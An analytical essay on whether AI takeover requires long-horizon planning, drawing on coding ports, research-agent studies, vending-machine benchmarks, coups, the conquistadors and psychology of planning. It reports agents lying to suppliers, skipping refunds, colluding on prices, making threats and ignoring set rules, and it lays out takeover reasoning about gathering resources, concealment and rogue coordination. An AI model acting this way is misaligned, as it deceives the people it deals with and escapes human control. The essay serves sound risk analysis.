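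The port seems to have gone well. All of Bun's tests passed before Sumner accepted the new version, and he has since counted 19 faults that the port introduced, all now fixed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new version is in wide use. However, Sumner's account is the only evidence of how the labour was divided.

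One decision in Bun's history did need foresight. Sumner chose Zig in 2021, soon after reading about it. Years later he was still fixing crashes and memory leaks, many of which came from combining Zig's manual memory management with JavaScript's garbage collection. He had kept Zig because changing languages would have meant a year without improvements, but now he could make the change in under two weeks.

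Cheap AI labour weakens Carlsmith's argument, at least for software. If planning is valuable because opportunities for trial and error are limited, it becomes less valuable when people can use AI to redo the work after a failed attempt. This doesn't apply to a dam or a clinical trial, where a mistake mostly wastes materials, harms patients or causes years of delay, rather than wasting labour.

### Research: open questions and a missing plan

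Unlike porting software, which has a known goal, open-ended research includes deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit and a separate allowance for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

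They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The authors also found the agents' first ideas sensible and much like their own early ones.

The agents failed in how they evaluated and revised their plans. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, often based on small, artificial tests. It spent the remaining time before its original deadline, about 110 hours, writing a paper that argued no such detector could work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from the evidence.

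The agents had useful feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They would rerun an experiment, but neither restarted the project, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

The harness did not make up for the agents' lack of judgement either. After seeing agents rush in trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues told them to explore for at least 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had done enough. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them. The researchers then repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model failed in much the same way, except that it ran out of money in just over two days, whereas the earlier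 agents had underspent.

The study is small, and its design leaves room for doubt. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Developers have since released stronger models. Still, the logs show that the agents could carry out each stage of a research plan but could not tell when the plan needed replacing, a specific weakness that is easier to check than a grade.

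The same team had earlier watched a similar agent using an older model build and ship an iPhone app on its own. Agents also do very well on research tasks where a computer can score each attempt, such as making a small language model train faster. In both cases the agent can quickly tell whether a change helped, so it can make a lot of progress by trial and error.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

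Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If half of all six-hour tasks need an intervention and interventions come at a constant rate, only about 1 per cent of 40-hour tasks would be completed without one. This is a rough guide at best, because constant rates have fitted METR's data on long tasks badly, but it suggests that a person is still steering most of the longer work. Some of the interventions may have supplied a password or a missing fact rather than helped with planning.

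OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Share of output is a poor measure of how important the planning was, because a decision to drop a line of research may take one sentence while the code for the experiment that prompted it takes thousands of lines. Sumner's two big decisions would hardly show up in such a count either.

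### Business: a shop that runs for months

Running a shop looks like a good test of long-term planning, because the shop has to survive for months and today's purchases limit what the owner can afford tomorrow. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The models found suppliers, ordered stock by email, set prices and had a second agent fill the machine.

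These scores come from early models and are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model failed in some of its runs.

The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain day and try to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. In another case, a supplier had sent the goods, but Claude 3.5 Haiku accused it of keeping the money and threatened legal action every day, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's.

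The models could mostly identify what a vending business has to do but failed to keep doing it, so their problem was consistent execution more than planning. Full memory was not the main cause, since most models kept selling until long after their memory had filled up. In tests with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

Andon Labs later extended the test to a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, and added an Arena in which several agents compete. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average, the best result at that time. The model also lied to suppliers to get better prices, promised a customer a refund that it never paid, and arranged with rival agents in the Arena to keep prices high. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and in some runs it referred to its situation as a simulation, so it might have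 behaved differently in a real shop. None of this conduct needed a long plan, because a lie that gets a discount saves money on the next order and a price agreement raises income within days.

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money over about a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought online for about $15. Around the start of April, it also claimed for a time to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie.

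The second phase, which Anthropic described that December, went much better. The business had expanded from San Francisco to New York and London, and newer models ran it with better tools for tracking stock and customers. Loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to simple procedures, such as having the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic had also added a second agent as chief executive to set goals and keep discipline, but it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused. Checklists for short tasks therefore helped more than an extra layer of management, though the manager shared many of the first agent's weaknesses.

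*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026) simulated a larger business. One agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 days, with 1,372 products to choose from, a shared warehouse, a three-day wait for orders and a charge for every visit to a machine. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales records from a real vending company. For comparison, they wrote a controller with fixed rules that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, refills the machines weekly and tests small price changes.

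| Operator | Average final assets (thousand yuan, from a start of 40) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based controller | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

All fifteen runs by language models made a profit, and none broke down as the early ones had, though the models still made more ordinary mistakes. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products, some of which weren't selling, six times in five weeks. DeepSeek's model paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out stock it didn't have, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly towards the end than near the beginning, though changes in season and stock may explain some of that.

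The rule-based controller never plans much further ahead than the next delivery, yet it beat four of five current models. Keeping a vending business going for half a year evidently does not require a half-year plan. Most of the work is a short cycle of ordering, stocking and pricing, repeated many times, with new sales figures every day. GPT-6.1 Sol earned much more than the controller, so better management could still raise earnings substantially, but Shi and colleagues attribute none of its lead to longer plans. Three runs per model in one simulated world are also too few to rank models whose results were close.

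A simulation like this leaves out the business decisions that most need foresight, such as whether to enter a new market, sign a ten-year lease or build a factory. Its agents can lose money, but they cannot make commitments that take years to reverse.

### Where someone has to hold the whole plan

People can divide a project into short tasks when they can check each piece soon after it is finished and the pieces affect one another only in ways settled beforehand. The Bun port met both conditions unusually well because the tests already existed. Much ordinary office work probably meets them too, including translation, bookkeeping and routine software maintenance.

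Dividing the work this way fails when the result of one piece can change what all the others should be. A failed experiment may mean that a research team should run another, collect different data or ask a different question. To choose well, somebody has to remember why the team made its earlier decisions and what it could still do with the time and money left. Such choices come up regularly in drug programmes, product development and most start-ups. These projects need a person, a single model or a system of several models to maintain a long plan.

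So premise 1 is true of many valuable projects, but the AI systems working on them don't necessarily need to be long-horizon planners. If Sumner's estimate is right, the Bun port replaced about 750 working days of human labour with 11, while a person kept control of the strategy. Those 11 days of an engineer's time almost certainly cost far less than the computing did, so a company could easily have afforded to leave the long-term planning to a person.

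Companies face pressure to automate planning as well, mainly because the people who plan become the slowest part of a project once agents do everything else. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Carlsmith likewise expects people to increasingly limit what AI systems could otherwise do, which would push companies towards more complete automation.

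He adds that developers might build planners even for work that does not need them. If flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have a reason to make flammable tables, even though their customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, training one general planner might cost less than designing a harness and procedures for every kind of job. The second phase of Project Vend needed new tools and rules for what was still a very small business, and Sumner had to adjust his workflows throughout the port. A company with thousands of different projects might well prefer to pay for a model that can organise them itself.

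## What planning a seizure of power would require

A model that could organise thousands of projects for a company might still lack much of what it would need to take power. Premise 2 is that taking power, and keeping it against human opposition, also requires long-horizon planning. No AI system has taken over a country, so the evidence for this premise comes from analysing what an attempt would involve and from the history of people who seized power.

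### The conditions for seeking power

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI system would have to meet before it sought power in the way that most worries him, which he calls going rogue. Four of them concern agency:

- The system is able to plan.
- Planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand.
- It has enough execution coherence to finish what it starts.
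- The plans it considers include at least one that involves going rogue.

An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, has everyday examples of people who don't meet the last two conditions. One person resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Another is asked to fetch some coffee and never considers taking over the world to make sure they get it.

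The system also has to care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, because power is mostly useful as a means to other things. It has to care about outcomes far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it.

The last condition is that going rogue has to look better to the system than its best alternative. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she will have to live abroad under a new identity. Roughly, the theft is worth it to her if

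*p*(*G* − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*L* > *S*

where *p* is her chance of success, *G* is what the money would be worth to her on the run, *c* is how much she minds lying and stealing, *L* is how bad failure would be, and *S* is the value of carrying on with her job. Suppose *G* is 6, *c* is 1, *L* is 4 and *S* is 3. At even odds the left side comes to 0.5, so she stays in her job. She would need a 78 per cent chance of success to change her mind.

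A better planner has a higher *p*, so it would find more attempts worth making, although it would also be better at recognising the hopeless ones. Carlsmith thinks older arguments about AI risk tend to assume a system so far ahead of everyone else that *p* is close to 1, with so many routes open to it that it can avoid any it objects to. Almost any use for extra power would then be reason enough to take it. He thinks the argument is much less clear for a system that might well fail.

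He also thinks developers are already trying to build systems that meet most of the agency conditions, because jobs such as "do this week-long coding project" and "run this company" require them. But in the Bun port, the system that met those conditions for 11 days included Sumner, who supplied the strategy.

He finds it harder to say whether commercial systems will care about outcomes far enough in the future. Some jobs, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio, require concern for fairly distant outcomes. But he sees no strong commercial argument for systems that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short for gathering power on a large scale to be worthwhile, even for a very competent agent. Developers might still create systems that care about the distant future by accident, for example by training a system to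 avoid harm without limiting how far ahead it should look.

### When gaining resources pays

Carlsmith points out that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to acquire more computing power, even if the extra power would help. We can calculate how much time is enough with simple algebra.

Suppose an agent produces one unit of output a day and cares only about its total output over the next *T* days. It could stop work for *k* days to gather resources, which would multiply its daily output by *m* from then on. If it carries on as before, it produces *T* units. If it stops to gather resources, it produces *m*(*T* − *k*). Gathering pays when

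*m*(*T* − *k*) > *T*, which rearranges to *T* > *mk*/(*m* − 1)

If doubling its output takes 10 days, the agent needs more than 20 days in total to benefit. A 10 per cent increase that took as long would require more than 110 days, and a tenfold increase just over 11. *T* has to exceed *k* however large the gain, since otherwise the agent has no time left to use what it has gathered.

The same rule applies to a joinery that closes for 10 days to install a saw that will double its output. A system that manages a company's investments constantly has to weigh short-term losses against later gains like this, so the calculation is commercially useful and innocent in itself. Whether it leads to harm depends on where the agent can get resources and what it is willing to do to get them.

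Opposition makes gathering resources less attractive. Suppose an agent with a span of concern of *T* days can spend *k* days trying to multiply its resources by *m*. The attempt works with probability *q*, and if it fails, people switch the agent off. The agent should go ahead only if *qm*(*T* − *k*) > *T*. If doubling its resources takes 10 days and has a 60 per cent chance of success, its span of concern must exceed 60 days, compared with 20 if success were certain. At a 50 per cent chance or less, doubling isn't worthwhile however long the span.

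If the agent can keep doubling its resources without opposition and cares about the next 100 days, it does best by spending the first 80 doing so, which gives it 5,120 units in total instead of 100. It doesn't need an 80-day plan for this, because it can check every 10 days and double again if more than 20 days remain. A long span of concern can therefore make an agent gather power without requiring it to plan far ahead, so long as its options stay much the same, though opponents would try to change those options.

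### What a takeover adds to ordinary work

Barak and Edelman suggest that a takeover might involve setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Most of this is ordinary work done under unusual conditions. Most large projects share the components in the first three rows of the table, but the other four are much less common.

| Component | Ordinary work that calls for it | How a takeover would differ |
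|---|---|---|
| Managing resources | A farmer decides how much grain to sell and how much to keep for seed | Very little |
| Delegating | A builder coordinates a dozen trades | Some helpers might refuse if they knew the purpose |
| Predicting other people | A shopkeeper sets prices | The people include governments and armies |
| Active opposition | A barrister argues a case, or a party fights an election | Opponents have more at stake and fewer rules to follow |
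| Concealment | A detective works undercover | Many people may be looking, possibly for years |
| No rehearsal | Engineers land a probe on another planet | Even testing the parts could give the plan away |
| No courts to enforce agreements | Diplomats negotiate a ceasefire | Partners have a great deal to gain from betrayal |

Each of the last four has some counterpart in legitimate work, so AI systems might learn to handle them by doing ordinary jobs. But few jobs combine all four. An undercover detective can call for help if she is exposed, and an engineer whose probe crashes can usually publish what went wrong and build another.

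Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to repair. An agent can often fix an error in a software project and carry on, but if an error in a secret project leads somebody to notice something, the agent can't undo that. If each of 50 steps has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of reaching the end unnoticed is about 60 per cent, however good the agent is at fixing its other mistakes. People might still take what they noticed for an ordinary fault and do nothing.

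The lack of courts matters if a takeover needs several AI systems to work together. Carlsmith distinguishes systems that cooperate because they share long-term goals from systems that strike a deal because each expects to gain. Copies of one model are more likely to share goals, though they might not if each wanted power for itself. Systems that made a deal would have to trust one another to honour it afterwards. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* calls the neglect of coordination between AI systems a weak point in the classic arguments.

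### Coups

Military coups are the largest collection of human cases. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by some part of the army, police or security forces to overthrow the government. The attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different (definitions quoted in Anderson, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, 2016).

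Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, not a battle that the stronger side wins or an election that the more popular side wins. Each officer's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side.

Suppose a colonel prefers the government to the plotters. His payoff is 2 if he backs the government and it wins, 1 if he backs the plotters and they win, and 0 if he backs the loser. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, he should join them when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above two-thirds. He will therefore help overthrow a government he prefers if he is confident enough that it will fall. If other officers reason the same way, a coup can succeed because many of them believe it already has.

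In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) recounts Singh's example of the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters called off their attack on parliament because they doubted their soldiers would obey.

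The decisive part of such a coup takes hours or days. Singh found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which suggests that position matters a great deal, though Sutton (2016) notes in a review of *Seizing Power* that this could also be because senior officers command more troops. A general may have spent thirty years reaching his rank without planning a coup, and then need only a short plan to carry one out. Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, models plotters who act as soon as their prospects justify the risk. He uses this to explain why about half of coups succeed, and why those with the least firepower succeed most often. If he is right, plotters need good judgement about when to act more than a long series of prepared moves.

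Singh's theory has critics. Orbach points out that seven of the eight coups Singh studied in depth happened in Ghana, and that ideology mattered a great deal in two earlier cases, Germany in 1944 and Japan in 1936. In Japan, junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo but hesitated once they had to deal with their seniors, and the coup collapsed after the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the flow of information, but loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them.

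The main limitation of this evidence for premise 2 is that Singh counts a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for a week. Successful plotters inherit an army, a tax office and a civil service whose staff mostly keep doing their jobs. AI systems that seized power would need people to keep obeying them or machines that could replace those people, and securing either could take much longer than the seizure. Coups are good evidence that insiders can take power without planning far ahead, but little evidence about keeping it.

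### The conquistadors

Outsiders have also taken power from much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, compares three cases from the early sixteenth century to argue that a small AI force might not need an overwhelming advantage:

| Leader | Force | Aim | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men at first | Conquer the Aztec empire | About two years, from 1519, to the final assault on the capital |
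| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers at first | Conquer the Inca empire | About 40 years, from 1532, to complete Spanish dominance |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Control the main ports of the Indian Ocean | About seven years, from 1506 |

Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, and says they had very ambitious long-term plans. But in his account, Cortés had a long-term aim and made up most of the plan as he went. Cortés knew very little about the Aztecs when he landed. He took their emperor hostage, then had to hurry back to the coast to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He returned to a revolt, fled the capital with heavy losses and rebuilt his army around a city that resented Aztec rule.

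In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquests like Cortés's as a gradual diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next. By the final assault, Cortés had only about 1,000 Spaniards but at least 80,000 local warriors. He could choose each move largely on its immediate merits because almost any new ally would be useful later.

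Some of Cortés's choices did constrain later ones. He destroyed his ships soon after landing so that his men couldn't retreat, which makes sense only as part of a longer campaign. Afonso's campaign involved more planning from the start. He and the Portuguese king settled on the strategy in 1506, and he had carried it out by 1513. But the Portuguese had by then spent more than a century sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts, so Afonso had plenty of experience to draw on.

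The three cases are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and he chose famous successes. When someone at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. Disease also helped the Spanish. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault on the Aztec capital, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that Cortés had made a lot of progress before it struck.

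Keeping power took longer than gaining it, and no single person planned how to do it. Readers who discussed the talk pointed out that the Spanish at first ruled through local elites and existing systems of tribute and labour. Direct control came much later, under people who had not taken part in the conquest.

These cases support a modest version of premise 2. Outsiders who want to take power need to keep a distant goal, plan well for the next few weeks or months, and revise their plans quickly when something goes wrong. This is still long-horizon planning, but it doesn't require working out every step in advance.

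### Does skill pay off at long range?

Barak and Edelman base their claim that elaborate strategies bring diminishing returns partly on weather forecasting. Forecasts have improved greatly with better technology, but they still lose accuracy quickly at longer ranges, and heavy computation helps most with forecasts of days to weeks.

A simple model shows why skill yields less at long range. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days until the forecast is useless. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds log₂(10) doublings, or about 6.6 days, whether forecasts previously lasted a week or a month. In a chain of independent steps, by contrast, cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the length of the tasks a system can complete by ten.

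Their other evidence comes from Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army, as reported by Dal Bó and colleagues:

| Occupation | Score above average (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
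| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if long-term leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

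This evidence is weak. Chief executives of larger companies have higher scores and higher pay than those of smaller ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if ability mattered less in bigger jobs. Medical schools select students for academic ability, so doctors' high scores partly reflect that selection. The high pay of chief executives could also mean that good long-term judgement is scarce and valuable but that the army's tests don't measure it. Human scores are also weak evidence about a system whose abilities might lie well outside the human range.

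The weather comparison is stronger, but it doesn't fit everything a planner cares about. Weather fluctuates around an average, whereas wealth and technology can build up for centuries. Barak and Edelman themselves cite a 10,000-fold rise in economic output since the scientific revolution. An investor in 1900 couldn't have predicted the next century's wars or inventions but could reasonably have expected that owning more capital would be useful. An agent can also keep correcting its course, just as a sailor can reach port without being able to forecast the wind two weeks ahead.

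A defender of the objection could answer that anyone can follow a simple rule like "gather more resources" without special foresight. That seems right, but it is not very reassuring. If two agents start with equal resources, and one doubles its resources every 10 days while the other takes 15, the first will have 16 times as much after 120 days. The faster agent could owe its lead entirely to better short-term work, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage. They would reply that people will have short-term AI too. The outcome would then depend on who has better tools and uses them faster, and long-range planning might matter very little.

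A reader of their essay objected that an AI system needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works. This is true, but the system would also have to recognise that strategy before trying it. If the world is chaotic that far ahead, the system might have no reliable way to tell the winning strategy from thousands of losing ones.

Tests of AI forecasting give Barak and Edelman some support. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. On a yes-or-no question, always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports older results from the ForecastBench benchmark, on which superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121. Leading models at the time scored about 0.122, even when they could see the crowd's forecasts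 on market questions. According to *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), work published in 2025 with larger models and extra training narrowed the gap to superforecasters but did not close it.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on all 104 matches of the tournament. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok each searched for evidence, gave probabilities and placed a virtual $100 bet on every match. None beat the betting market's Brier score, and all four lost money when they bet against the market. Their overall returns ranged from a loss of 18 per cent to a gain of 10 per cent.

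A betting market is a demanding comparison because it combines the knowledge of many people, and football involves a lot of luck. Developers have also released stronger models since. More importantly, the matches were not long-range events, and the models could not influence them. A planner needs to predict the effects of different actions, possibly years ahead, and these benchmarks don't test that. They show no sign of a large AI advantage at forecasting, but they can't show whether one would appear over longer periods.

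### Routes that need little long-range planning

People could also lose control without any AI system planning to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI, without openly hostile systems, could end in catastrophe by slowly eroding human influence over the systems that run society. A company may replace some staff with AI because it is cheaper, and a ministry may do the same because it is faster. Each decision can make sense to the people making it, even if none of them would have chosen the combined result.

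*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single one responsible. In the pathway it describes, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Making each system a worse planner would do little to prevent this.

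*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and customers, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might struggle to maintain them. The process could then stall, or people could reverse it, before their loss of control became permanent.

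Gradual disempowerment is one of the passive scenarios that premise 2 leaves out, but it could make a deliberate takeover much easier. Once AI systems ran most companies and public offices, they might only need to refuse to give control back. Their position would be much like that of Singh's senior officers, whose careers had already put them close to power.

Several systems could also go rogue without a common plan. Carlsmith imagines that one company's most advanced model goes rogue and people ask another company's model to help stop it. The second model then goes rogue for its own reasons. Each would still need some ability to plan, but neither would have to coordinate with the other or foresee the combined result.

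People could also do the planning themselves and use AI to carry it out. If they stayed in charge, the result would be a human seizure of power rather than an AI takeover. Kokotajlo suggests that they might not stay in charge, since a faction could win with the help of AI advisers that ended up as the real rulers.

How much planning a takeover needs therefore depends largely on the AI system's starting position. A system with few resources and alert opponents would need a long campaign, so limiting its planning ability could help prevent a takeover. If people had already put the system in charge of most of what they depend on, those limits would help less by then, and keeping people in those positions would have been more important.

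## Whether planning is one ability in people

Premise 3 is that valuable work and a takeover need the same planning ability, which carries over from one domain to the other. For more than a century, psychologists have studied how skills transfer between domains, though mostly with puzzles, games and short training courses, not year-long projects.

Suppose a woman who organises weddings for a living agrees to run a friend's campaign for the town council. How well she does depends on what kind of ability planning is:

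- General ability: planning is a single ability that works everywhere. She is good at it, so she should run a good campaign once she has the basic facts.
- General procedure: planning is a method that works only as well as the world model and evaluation available in each domain. She will set subgoals, prepare backups and notice when something has gone wrong, but she will choose badly until she learns what wins votes.
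- Separate skills: planning is a bundle of skills that people learn one at a time. She starts about where any other beginner would, except for tasks that weddings and campaigns share, such as booking halls.

Premise 3 is true if planning is a general ability and mostly false if it is a bundle of separate skills. If planning is a general procedure, the premise is true only of a planner that also understands the new domain. The hypotheses make different predictions:

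| | General ability | General procedure | Separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good planner enters a new domain | Plans well | Plans well after learning the domain | Plans like a beginner, apart from shared tasks |
| Practice in one domain | Helps in every domain, if practice can improve the ability | Helps mostly in that domain | Helps only in that domain and close relatives |
| Brain injury | Harms planning in every domain | Can harm planning in every domain, even where knowledge survives | Can harm one kind of planning and spare the rest |

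Planning could be a general ability that differs between people but barely changes with training. In the same way, basketball players are tall, but playing basketball doesn't make anyone taller.

### Chess players and a puzzle

Chess players spend years planning in one domain, so psychologists have tested whether they also plan well outside it. The usual test is the Tower of London, in which a person moves balls between three pegs to reach a target arrangement. Like chess, it requires people to imagine a series of moves and judge the position they would produce.

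*Planning abilities and chess* (Unterrainer, Kaller and colleagues, 2006) compared 25 chess players with 25 people who didn't play. The chess players did better on planning problems, especially difficult ones. The groups did not differ on tests of working memory or on Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). But the chess players also took longer, most of all on problems they got wrong, so they may have done better because they tried harder.

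Unterrainer's group checked this in 2011 by limiting the time people had to plan. The players' advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, then reported results for 25 much stronger players, including seven grandmasters, and 25 psychology students. Without a time limit, the players solved 98 per cent of the problems and the students 72 per cent. The table gives the players' advantage in standard deviations:

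| Study | Players' average chess rating | Time limit | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unterrainer and colleagues, 2006 | 1683 | No | 0.72 | 0.05 to 1.39 |
| Unterrainer and colleagues, 2011 | 1809 | Yes | 0.25 | −0.34 to 0.84 |
| Campitelli and colleagues | 2405 | No | 1.23 | 0.54 to 1.92 |

The two earlier results conflict less than they seem to. The difference between 0.72 and 0.25 is about one standard error, so chance could easily account for it. Campitelli and colleagues add that looking ahead takes time, so a time limit may stop players from using the skill the test is meant to measure.

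None of these studies can show that chess made anyone a better planner. People who already plan well may be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Campitelli and colleagues also didn't control for intelligence, and the strong players may have been more intelligent than the students. A meta-analysis they cite found that chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher on tests related to intelligence. But *The effect of chess on cognition* compared 19 players with 19 other people on 27 measures and found one significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Samples that small would detect only large differences.

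The strong players were also more patient. They chose a larger sum later over money now 49 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the students. This hints that people who plan better may also care about outcomes further into the future. But the result rests on three questions, and patient people may just be more attracted to chess.

### Whether training carries over

To test whether practice in one domain improves performance in others, researchers have to assign people to training and compare them with a control group. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses of such experiments, covering 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The training consisted of memory exercises, video games, music, chess or games that involve physical exercise.

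People got better at tasks closely related to the ones they practised, which psychologists call near transfer. Far transfer, which is improvement on loosely related tasks, averaged 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when Gobet and Sala corrected for publication bias and included only experiments with an active control group, which did another activity instead of nothing. Their earlier review, *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), found the same pattern for chess, music and memory training, with smaller effects in better-designed experiments.

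For chess, the corrected estimate was 0.01, but only three samples had an active control group. The training in these studies is also usually short, and the outcomes are mostly cognitive tests and school results, not plans for real projects. Running building sites for twenty years might teach something that a short course of chess lessons doesn't.

Even so, these results are strong evidence against a general ability that people can easily improve by practising in one domain. They fit an old theory of Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, which *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* summarises as the claim that learning transfers between two domains to the extent that they share features. The theory resembles the separate-skills hypothesis but is also compatible with a general procedure. Most adults may already know the procedure, in which case a chess course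 would mainly teach them about chess.

### What improves with practice

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) examines what changes as people get better at planning in one game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game takes a minute to learn but has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, far too many to search.

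The researchers couldn't observe planning directly, so they fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting patterns such as three in a row, follows the most promising line of play, and drops moves that look bad. It also overlooks some patterns at random, as people do. The researchers used the settings that best reproduced a player's choices to estimate how many moves ahead the player looked, how often the player missed a pattern, and how well the player judged positions.

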